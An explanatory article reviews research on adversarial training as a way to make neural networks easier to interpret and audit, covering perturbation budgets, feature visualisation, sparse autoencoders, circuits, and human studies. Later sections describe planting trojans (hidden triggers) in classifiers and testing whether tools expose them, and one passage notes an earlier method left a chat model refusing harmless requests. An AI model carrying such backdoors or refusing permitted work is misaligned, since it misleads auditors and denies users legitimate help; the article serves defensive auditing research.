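# Adversarial training as a way to make AI models easier to interpret and audit

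## What does it mean to make a model robust in order to inspect it?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network err. Researchers developed it as a defence after finding, in the early 2010s, that image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, would misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Training on altered pictures made the classifiers much harder to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, as a side effect, the weights of an adversarially trained digit classifier had become "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of its ordinary counterpart.

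Some researchers now propose using adversarial training to make models easier to inspect. A neural network learns its internal workings from data, and nobody writes them down. To find out why a model gave an answer, or whether it has a hidden fault, people have to rely on tools that probe its weights and its activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next). The results are often hard to interpret. The researchers hope that first training the model to be stable under perturbation will make them easier to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) makes this one of four objectives of a research programme. Below, a robust model is one that has gone through adversarial training, and a standard model is its counterpart without it.

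### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake. In the best-known one, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that Google's classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly and shifted every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

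Their explanation comes down to addition. The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 values. If the weights average 0.01, a shift of 0.007 apiece moves the total by about 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Deep networks are more complicated than one big sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the trick to work. (Rival explanations exist, and they matter here, because each gives a different reason why robustness might go together with legibility.)

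The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value means little without the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale lets every pixel value move by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

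"Robust" therefore always means "robust to this kind of change, up to this size". Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, retrained an image classifier against norm-bounded attacks and then tested it against eighteen other kinds of attack. Most of the versions they saved during the retraining were more vulnerable to those other attacks than the original classifier.

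### The objective, and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the right one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

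Here x is an input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that most raises the loss on each training example. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If training drives this average close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget can fool the network, because even the worst one produces only a small loss.

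Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats a small move several times:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each input value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the size, α is the length of the step, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

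Their recipe for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. For example, a pixel value that starts at 120 in a photograph of a frog may range from 112 to 128.

The program starts from a random point within the budget, say 123 for this pixel. It runs the network on the image, computes the loss and works backwards to get the gradient for every pixel. If the gradient here is positive, the pixel goes up to 125. On the next pass it goes to 127, and on the next to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The other 3,071 values in the photograph move at the same time, each up or down according to its own gradient, and any of them may reverse if that gradient changes sign. After seven passes a person would still see a frog, but the network does worse on the picture. The program adjusts the weights only then, with one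 ordinary training step on the altered picture and the label "frog". The next time it uses the same photograph, it starts from a new random point and repeats the attack against the updated weights.

It isn't obvious that adversarial training works, because each weight update treats the altered picture as fixed, even though the worst alteration depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the worst perturbation is found exactly, and neither holds for real networks. The argument therefore rests on their experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

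Two substitutes that need less computation do much worse. The first replaces the seven small steps with a single large one. Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted change is large, the network overfits to the narrow set of images that one step produces and has no resistance to a multi-step attack. The second uses random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images whose pixels were randomly shifted by the full permitted amount, and it still misread 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared to 89.4% without any such training and 17.9% after adversarial training. The effects of random changes to thousands of values mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push the model toward a mistake.

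### Where the perturbation goes

An image can be changed by a tiny amount, but text can't, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model, however, first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed slightly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings of a text classifier during training to make it steadier. They did not offer this as a defence, since a perturbed embedding matches no actual word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embeddings anyway.

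Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues later used perturbed embeddings for defense. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), they found that chat models trained against these perturbations also resisted attacks written in real text. Their method needed about 1/299 of the computation of R2D2, an earlier method that searched for hostile strings of text during training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes perturbing embeddings or hidden layers as a common way to avoid the computation that search requires.

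The objective barely changes. The minimum over weights and the average over data stay as they were, and only the place where δ enters is different:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{input:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\\
\text{token embeddings:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for each token } i} L\big(f(E(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\\
\text{hidden layer:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)
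\end{aligned}$$

In the middle line, E is the embedding lookup and f is the rest of the network. In the last line, h is the layers up to a chosen point and g is the layers after it. Training with the perturbation at a hidden layer is called latent adversarial training (LAT). Casper and colleagues motivate it by the difficulty of finding failures from outside. Testers may never find the input that triggers a bad behaviour, but perturbing the internal representation of the relevant concept might trigger it directly. This method is less realistic, since a perturbed hidden state need not correspond to any input. They reduce this problem by keeping each perturbed activation within the range of the unperturbed ones.

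Perturbations inside a network are harder to measure than perturbations to an image. Pixels have a fixed scale, but a network can change the scale of its own activations, so it can make a perturbation of size ε negligible by making those activations much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen when they perturbed hidden layers. Miyato and colleagues prevented it by normalising the embeddings, while Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of a model's embeddings. An ε of 0.1 for a language model therefore cannot be compared with an ε of 8 for an image classifier, and the same ε in two language-model papers may describe quite different attacks.

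### What the inspectors look for

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. For example, a language model's activations might move along a particular direction whenever the text is about Paris. Some features are non-robust, meaning that they predict the right label on ordinary data but a small perturbation to the input can flip them. An example is a faint texture that happens to appear in photographs of cats.

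Feature synthesis means generating an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, direction or output, to show what it responds to. For example, an inspector might start from random noise, adjust the pixels to raise a classifier's "dog" output as high as possible, and then look at the resulting image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) is the standard introduction to the technique for image networks.

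This is almost the same procedure as in the frog example, except that the attacker follows the gradient to raise the loss and the inspector follows it to raise an activation. If tiny, meaningless changes can sway a network, the inspector's search is likely to end on such changes and produce a picture that looks like static. Adversarial training teaches the network not to respond to them, so the search should have to put something recognisable into the picture.

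In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) explained a classifier's decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse it, such as the strokes that would turn a handwritten 9 into a 4. Adversarial examples also use small changes to reverse a decision, but in an explanation, a person should be able to make sense of the change. Where the researchers could retrain the classifier, they added adversarial examples to its training data, and the explanations became more realistic.

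Work on language models relies more on decomposing activations. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of place names, since a language model can refer to far more of them than it has dimensions to store them in. The paper also presents one theory of where adversarial examples come from, which is that they exploit this interference.

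A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation x as a sum of a few learned directions, x ≈ Σ wᵢdᵢ, with most of the weights wᵢ at zero. For example, Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained SAEs with 12,288 directions each on a 768-dimensional layer, with about 32 directions active for any one token.

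A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces is its faithfulness, which Elimadi defines as

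$$F=\frac{Y(\text{circuit})-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where Y is the model's score on the task. In Elimadi's main task the model must finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", and Y is the margin by which it prefers "Anna" to "Tom". The corrupted prompt swaps the names. To score a circuit, one keeps the connections in it at the values they take on the clean prompt and sets every other connection to its value on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the margin is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and +3.2 with only the circuit kept clean. Then F is 7.2 divided by 8, or 90%.

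An audit is an organised search for hidden faults or objectives in a model. For example, an auditor might receive an image classifier containing a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. A colleague has planted the trojan, and the auditor has a week to find the trigger.

### Which model to make robust

"Robustify the model" can mean three different things, and people who argue about the proposal do not always mean the same one.

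A developer can make the deployed model itself robust. Xhonneux and colleagues took this approach with five open chat models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. They searched for embedding perturbations that would make a particular harmful answer likely, and trained the models to reply "Sorry, I can't do that" despite them. Their aim was security, but an inspector would also benefit, because the model being inspected is the one the public uses. However, any loss of ability also affects users. Xhonneux and colleagues showed that the earlier R2D2 method had produced a model that often refused harmless requests.

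Alternatively, the developer can leave the deployed model alone and make a robust copy for study. Users lose nothing, since the copy is never deployed. In an experiment of this kind, Elimadi took one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and continued training two versions of it on the same billion tokens in the same order, one with embedding attacks and one without. An attack that raised the standard version's loss by 1.642 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) raised the robust version's by only 0.362.

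A finding about the robust copy may not hold for the original model. Both twins completed the name task correctly more than 99% of the time, but on a second task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the standard twin scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442. Adversarial training might also remove a fault that an auditor is looking for. Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training to remove trojans from models, and an auditor who studied such a copy could wrongly conclude that the original has no trojan.

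The third option is to make just one component robust. This could be the image encoder that turns pictures into activations for a language model, or a monitor, which is a smaller classifier that reads a larger model's text and flags what looks dangerous. One of Casper and colleagues' test cases could serve as a monitor. They trained a classifier to pick out passages in which people get hurt, using perturbations at the third of its 24 layers. Because a monitor has a single job, it takes little compute to retrain and has no general abilities to lose. But a readable monitor would only show an inspector what it is likely to miss, not why the larger model writes what it writes.

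### The claims the proposal rests on

Whichever model the developer picks, the proposal works only if robust models are easier to interpret, this helps people find faults, and the drawbacks of adversarial training are acceptable.

"Easier to read" can mean different things. Goodfellow and colleagues based their remark on pictures of a small network's weights. Elimadi measures how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations, how many SAE features take part in a task, and how many connections a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. The circuit measure does not always agree with the other two. A gain on one of these measures does not show that the network as a whole is easier to understand.

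Legibility also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find a model's faults. A classifier could yield clear synthesised pictures of dogs and trucks while the one feature that matters, a trojan's trigger, never appears in any of them. The direct test would be to plant faults in a robust model and a standard one, give them to separate teams of inspectors, and count the faults each team finds. Planting faults is routine. Casper and colleagues put eight trojans into an image classifier, four triggered by a small patch pasted onto the picture and four by something that occurs naturally in photographs. They then measured how well further training removed the trojans, not whether an inspector could have found them.

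Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed inputs) of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still classified only 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. Using seven attack steps per weight update also takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. When trained against a strong attacker, small networks sometimes learned to give the same answer to every picture.

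*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) predicted from small artificial networks that robust models might be more interpretable but would also perform worse, since a network that gives up superposition has to represent fewer features. If that is right, robust models are easier to interpret partly because they represent less.

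## Are robust image classifiers easier to visualize, and does that help find faults?

Goodfellow and colleagues got their more interpretable digit classifier as a by-product of work on security. A few years later, a group at Tsinghua University used adversarial training to make networks more interpretable. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) questioned how researchers label the units of an image classifier. (A unit is one output channel of a layer, which many papers call a neuron.) Researchers usually run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. If nearly all of them show the heads of birds, the researchers call the unit a bird-head detector.

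### Do the labels survive an attack?

Dong and colleagues tested such labels on 500,000 adversarial images, ten made from each photograph in the validation set of ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They optimised each image to make three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) all assign it to a category that the networks had rated very unlikely for the original photograph. They used three networks because a shared error is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Then, for each unit, they collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

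One unit in VGG-16 had looked like a bird-head detector. Among the adversarial images, it responded to all kinds of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to images that actually showed birds. The label had been accurate only for ordinary photographs, where a bird in the picture and the answer "bird" nearly always occur together. Dong and colleagues concluded that units like this one respond to patches that usually go with a particular answer, rather than detecting objects.

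Their remedy was adversarial training with an extra term:

$$L=\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x^*),y\big)+\beta\,\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x^*)\rVert_2^2$$

Here x is a photograph, x* an adversarial version of it, y the correct label and φ the activations of the last convolutional layer. The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the photograph and on its adversarial version, weighted equally (α = 0.5). The last term, the consistency loss (β = 0.1), grows when the attack changes φ. Dong and colleagues added it because training on correct labels alone makes the final output more stable but still lets the activations in earlier layers change.

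After this training, the real images and the adversarial images that most activated a given unit showed similar things. The attacks also changed the network's activations less. In the standard ResNet-18, an adversarial image's activations were on average 1.34 times as far from those of real images in its true category as the real images' activations were from one another. In the robust version, the ratio was 0.98.

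Dong and colleagues also showed how an inspector might use such a network. In one case, the network labelled an adversarial picture of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. When they looked for the units that had contributed most to that answer, they found a bird unit among them. Birds have little to do with vans, so a person could tell that something had gone wrong. This is a good illustration of the proposal's aim, but Dong and colleagues did not count how often people would catch an error this way.

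### Consistency on ordinary images barely changed

A shorter version under the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), used a cheaper attack with a single step and put a number on how consistent a unit is. To understand the score, imagine drawing two images at random from those that activate the unit and rating how similar their categories are. The average rating over all such pairs is the unit's consistency:

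$$\mathrm{consis}(n)=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of the activating images that contain concept i, and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between two categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Two images from the same category get a similarity rating of 1. "Tabby cat" and "kitty cat" are two steps apart, and "Persian cat" and "wolfhound" are four steps apart. With σ = 1, the value in the 2017 version, their ratings are about 0.14 and 0.0003. A unit therefore scores high only if almost everything that activates it comes from a few closely related categories.

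The table gives the average over the units of the last convolutional layer, first for the standard network and then for the robust one. It also gives top-1 clean accuracy, which is how often the network's best guess is right on unaltered images.

| Network | Consistency, all images | Consistency, adversarial images | Top-1 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 → 0.0161 | 0.0116 → 0.0121 | 54.6% → 43.9% |
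| VGG-16 | 0.0296 → 0.0287 | 0.0187 → 0.0220 | 68.2% → 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 → 0.0251 | 0.0133 → 0.0206 | 66.3% → 54.0% |

Across all images, units in the robust networks scored slightly lower than units in the standard networks. The robust networks had an advantage only under attack. In ResNet-18, the standard network's score on adversarial images was about half its score on all images, while the robust network's was less than a fifth lower. Adversarial training therefore did not make units easier to label from ordinary photographs, but it gave some assurance that a label still holds when someone has tampered with the image.

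That assurance is weaker than the table suggests, because the same kind of single-step attack produced both the training images and the ImageNet test images. A network trained against single-step attacks may resist few others. Dong and colleagues also ran a test with a multi-step attack on Broden, a set of images with detailed labels for things like colours, textures, parts and objects. They counted the units whose responses matched a label. In VGG-16, the share of units that matched an object under attack was 6.4% in the standard network and 17.4% in the robust one. In ResNet-18 it hardly differed, at 6.1% and 6.8%. On ordinary Broden images, the clearest change was a rise in texture units, from 12.7% to 21.3% in ResNet-18, where the share of object units stayed at 33.8%.

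The two versions also report quite different losses of accuracy. The 2017 paper reports a drop of 1% to 4%, but this is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Its top-1 figures fell by 2.1 to 5.4 points. The 2019 paper reports a drop of "about 10%", and its top-1 figures fell by 5.6 to 12.3 points. ResNet-18 lost about 2 points under the 2017 recipe and 12 under the 2019 one, so the loss depends heavily on how the developer trains the network.

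People played only a small part in this work. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 units and chose the unit that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. Their choices matched the score in the 2017 paper, an earlier form of the consistency measure, 84% to 89% of the time. This supports the score as a measure, but it does not show that people understand robust networks better, because the volunteers did not compare a robust network with a standard one.

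### Pictures from plain gradient ascent

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) dropped the consistency term and used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues unchanged. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and compared them with standard ones. Most of their results come from Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. They studied the activations in the last layer before the output, which they call the representation, R(x).

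Their first experiment asks what an image looks like if the network treats it as nearly the same as another image:

$$x_1'=x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Suppose a program changes the pixels of a dog photograph, over 10,000 small steps, to bring its representation in the network's last layer as close as possible to that of a fish photograph. With a standard network, the two representations become almost identical, but the changed picture often still looks like the dog. With a robust network, it comes to resemble the fish. The procedure also works when the starting point is random noise, and when the target shows something outside the nine categories.

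Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the picture could change from its starting point. In a standard network, a small change was enough to match the target's representation closely. In a robust network, the representations stayed far apart until the permitted change was much larger than the budget of 3.0. This is a little surprising, because adversarial training only requires stability close to each training image.

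The second experiment is feature synthesis in its simplest form. The program picks one component i of the representation and follows the gradient for 200 steps to make it as large as possible:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\delta}R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

In the standard network, the activation rose as intended, but the picture often looked much like the starting image or filled up with abstract patterns. In the robust network, the search produced recognisable things, such as stripes for one component and red limbs for another. A component gave the same kind of picture whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and the test photographs that activated it most showed the same thing. When the search stopped early, as soon as the chosen component was larger than all the others, it added stripes to a photograph and left the rest of the scene in place.

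People who visualise standard networks usually avoid meaningless pictures by adding hand-made priors, which are rules that favour natural-looking images. A program might shift and rotate the picture at random between steps, or search only among images that a separate generator can produce. These rules improve the pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that they make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network. Even with such rules, the last layer of a standard network tends to give pictures without a clear subject. *Feature Visualization* reported this first for GoogLeNet, and Engstrom and colleagues found much the same for VGG16.

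Plain gradient ascent works on a robust network without these rules, so the pictures reflect that network more directly. But the developer still imposes a prior during training by choosing the perturbations that the network must ignore. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a way to impose a human prior on what the network learns. A robust copy may therefore give clear pictures partly because it has stopped using the features that make the original hard to visualise.

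The evidence is the pictures themselves. Engstrom and colleagues chose many of the photographs and components at random, which gives some protection against showing only the best, but they did not have people use the results for any task. Clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.4% on the nine categories, and by considerably more on the full ImageNet.

### Why the gradients look like something

Both experiments follow the input gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output. Displayed as a picture, the gradient of a standard network looks like noise, while in the gradient of a robust network one can often make out the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Photographs are rare among all possible arrangements of pixels, and they lie on what the paper calls the data manifold,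 a thin surface in the space of all possible images. A change along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by making a dog's ears longer. A change that leaves the surface adds something like static.

As a toy example, suppose images have only two pixels, and both have the same brightness t in every real image, so the manifold is a straight line. One classifier computes 3x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₁ + x₂. Both give 2t on every real image, so no test on real images can tell them apart. But their gradients are (3, −1) and (1, 1). An inspector who starts from a real image and follows the first gradient will brighten one pixel and darken the other, producing an image that never occurs, while following the second will brighten both equally and produce another real image.

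An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move the first classifier's output by 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, and the second's by 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Adversarial training therefore favours the second classifier, which does just as well on real data.

Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of a gradient is useless in this sense by splitting it into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it:

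$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\nabla_x f-\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2}$$

In the toy case, ρ is 0.8 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. They prove that, for very small random noise, ρ equals the share of the network's reaction to noise that comes from the off-manifold part. A network's gradients therefore look like real images exactly when it reacts little to changes leading away from real images, a property they call off-manifold robustness.

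Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training mainly removes a classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, even though the attacker may push in any direction. A classifier needs to react to some changes along the manifold, because those are the changes that turn a cat into a dog, so removing that sensitivity would increase the ordinary loss, while removing off-manifold sensitivity would not. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks, and they support it with experiments.

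In the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with increasing emphasis on robustness. They estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They compared the classifiers' gradients with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that computes how to change each pixel to make a picture more like real ones. They then used an automated measure of visual similarity to score how close each classifier's gradient was to the changes the diffusion model computed.

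As training put more emphasis on robustness, the networks at first became less sensitive off the manifold but stayed about as sensitive along it, and their gradients came to look more like the generator's. Past a certain point, the networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold, accuracy fell steeply and the gradients began to look worse. Srinivas and colleagues found the same decline when they trained excessively robust models on a version of ImageNet with smaller images. So a developer who makes a robust copy for study would get the clearest gradients from a moderate budget, at which the network is still accurate, rather than from the largest budget that training can handle.

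Under this explanation, Srinivas and colleagues expect the best possible classifier's gradients to pick out the object only if the background carries no information about the category. In a dataset with many diverse categories, the background often does carry information, so even a perfect classifier's gradient would cover much of the picture. An inspector might mistake this for noise, even though the network has good reason to use the background.

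### Does it have to be adversarial training?

Srinivas and colleagues found the same rise and fall with two methods that don't use adversarial attacks. One penalises large input gradients, and the other averages the network's output over random noise. In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) suspect that robust networks are easier to interpret mainly because they are stable under random noise near the training images, and that resistance to the worst possible perturbation matters less.

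To test this, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each training picture they generate five random perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length ε, run the perturbed pictures through the network, and record how much the activation of each unit changes on average. They define the penalty through a normalised sensitivity for each unit, but the normalisation cancels, which leaves

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,|M_i|}\sum_{j}D_{ij}$$

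where Dᵢⱼ is the average change in unit j of layer i and |Mᵢ| is the number of units in that layer. In other words, the penalty adds up the average change in every layer.

They judged the result using attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. A map is faithful if removing the pixels it scores highly changes the prediction. (This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, defined earlier.) A map is sparse if a few pixels carry most of the score, which makes it easier to understand. The table shows some of their results on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

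| Network | Training | Faithfulness estimate | Sparseness | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10 | standard | −0.22 | 0.59 | 97% | 0% |
| PreResNet10 | adversarial | 0.42 | 0.64 | 79% | 58% |
| PreResNet10 | sensitivity penalty | 0.46 | 0.68 | 90% | 49% |
| VGG19 | standard | −0.18 | 0.64 | 96% | 2% |
| VGG19 | adversarial | −0.22 | 0.69 | 94% | 42% |
| VGG19 | sensitivity penalty | −0.08 | 0.74 | 93% | 13% |

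Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust models are more interpretable than standard ones and that their penalty does better still. The faithfulness scores for PreResNet10 fit both claims. In VGG19, however, the adversarially trained network's maps were less faithful than the standard network's, both on the measure in the table and on a second one.

The comparison between the penalty and adversarial training is also somewhat uneven. In PreResNet10, adversarial training used a fairly large ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and left the network with 79% clean accuracy, compared to 90% with the penalty. Given the curves that Srinivas and colleagues found, a smaller budget might have produced better maps. The comparison is fairer in VGG19, where the two networks have nearly the same clean accuracy. The penalty still gave better maps, even though the network trained with it resisted attacks far less well. If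 that result holds elsewhere, a developer who only wants a network that is easier to interpret may not need adversarial training.

A program computes all of these scores, and their design somewhat favours steady networks. For example, another of the paper's criteria is how little the map changes when the picture changes slightly, and a network that has learned not to react to slight changes will do well on it.

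### What people can do with the pictures

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict what activates a unit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little, then picked which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The example images were real photographs in one condition and computer-generated in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 84 units at random from each of nine ImageNet models, had 30 people judge every unit, and collected more than 130,000 responses.

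The nine models included a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. With synthesised examples, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on any other model, including the standard one, except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the synthesis recipe. This is stronger evidence than a display of pictures, because the experiment tests whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do. The benefit is also not limited to plain gradient ascent, since Zimmermann and colleagues used the established recipe, which already tries to suppress meaningless patterns.

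But real photographs helped people far more than synthesised images did, in the robust network as in all the others. With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time with every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. This fits with Dong and colleagues' 2019 finding that adversarial training barely changed the consistency of units on the full image set.

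Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could. People chose between the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the photographs came from slightly less extreme positions (the 99th percentile), people shown synthesised examples did little better than guessing, and people shown real examples also did much worse. They ran this harder version on the standard ResNet-50 and one other network, but not on the robust one, so it is unclear whether the robust network's advantage would hold.

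Real photographs work much better than synthesised images, but they can only show what is already in the collection. A unit might respond both to birds and to a particular sticker, but if the inspector has no photograph of the sticker, the unit will look like a bird detector. Synthesis can, in principle, produce an image of the sticker.

### Searching for planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned this into a test. (Casper also led the work on latent adversarial training described earlier.) They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small fraction of its training images and training it for two more passes over the data. Because they knew what the triggers were, they could check whether a tool helped people find them.

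Four of the trojans respond to a small patch. For example, the network labels a photograph with a smiley emoji pasted into it a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. Another four respond to the style of the whole image, so the network labels a piggy bank redrawn in the texture of jellybeans a ruler. The last four respond to an ordinary object in the scene. The network labels a photograph containing a fork a cicada, though only 30.8% of the time. Half of the patch and style trojans each work on only one category of image. For instance, a green star makes the network label a wallet an orangutan, but the network learned to ignore the star on other things. The trojans lowered the network's clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

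Casper and colleagues first tested sixteen tools that make attribution maps. They gave the tools a large advantage by running them on images that already contained a patch trigger, so the tools only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

They then tried nine synthesis tools, which had to produce the trigger without any such images. For each tool, they showed its pictures to 100 people, who chose the trigger from a list of eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none helped much with the style trojans. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools at once gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

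Among the best tools was one that Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman had introduced in 2021, which they call robust feature-level adversaries. Instead of changing pixels directly, it changes the internal activations of an image generator, so that whatever comes out is something the generator can draw. The program pastes the generated patch into photographs, applies random transformations, and adjusts the generator's activations until the classifier gives the target answer. ("Robust" here means that the patch keeps working under those transformations. The classifier itself had no adversarial training.)

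The 2023 paper adds two variants that performed about as well. One retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other searches for natural images that produce activations in the classifier similar to those from the generated patches, because natural images are easier for people to describe.

These tools address the same problem as Engstrom and colleagues, but they use a generator to restrict the pictures that the search can reach, whereas adversarial training changes the network. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even when a patch synthesised with a generator looks like a recognisable object, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in it that people do not notice. This should happen less often in a robust network, at least for patterns small enough to fall within the budget.

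They also found that pictures of the inner units that contribute most to the target answer were less useful than pictures of the output for that answer. They suggest that several units together usually recognise a trigger, and that a picture of any one unit is often a distraction. Most of the gains that Engstrom and Zimmermann reported for robust networks concern inner units, so they may not be what someone searching for a trojan needs.

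The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. People chose from eight options that included the right answer, and Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than naturally occurring faults. The test also used only twelve trojans, and the tools might rank differently on other kinds.

### The same test on a robust network

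None of the networks in this benchmark had gone through adversarial training, so the scores don't show whether triggers are easier to find in a robust network. One could settle this with the direct test described earlier, putting the same twelve trojans in a robust ResNet-50 and a standard one and running the same tools on both. Engstrom and colleagues have released their code and models, which would provide the two starting networks.

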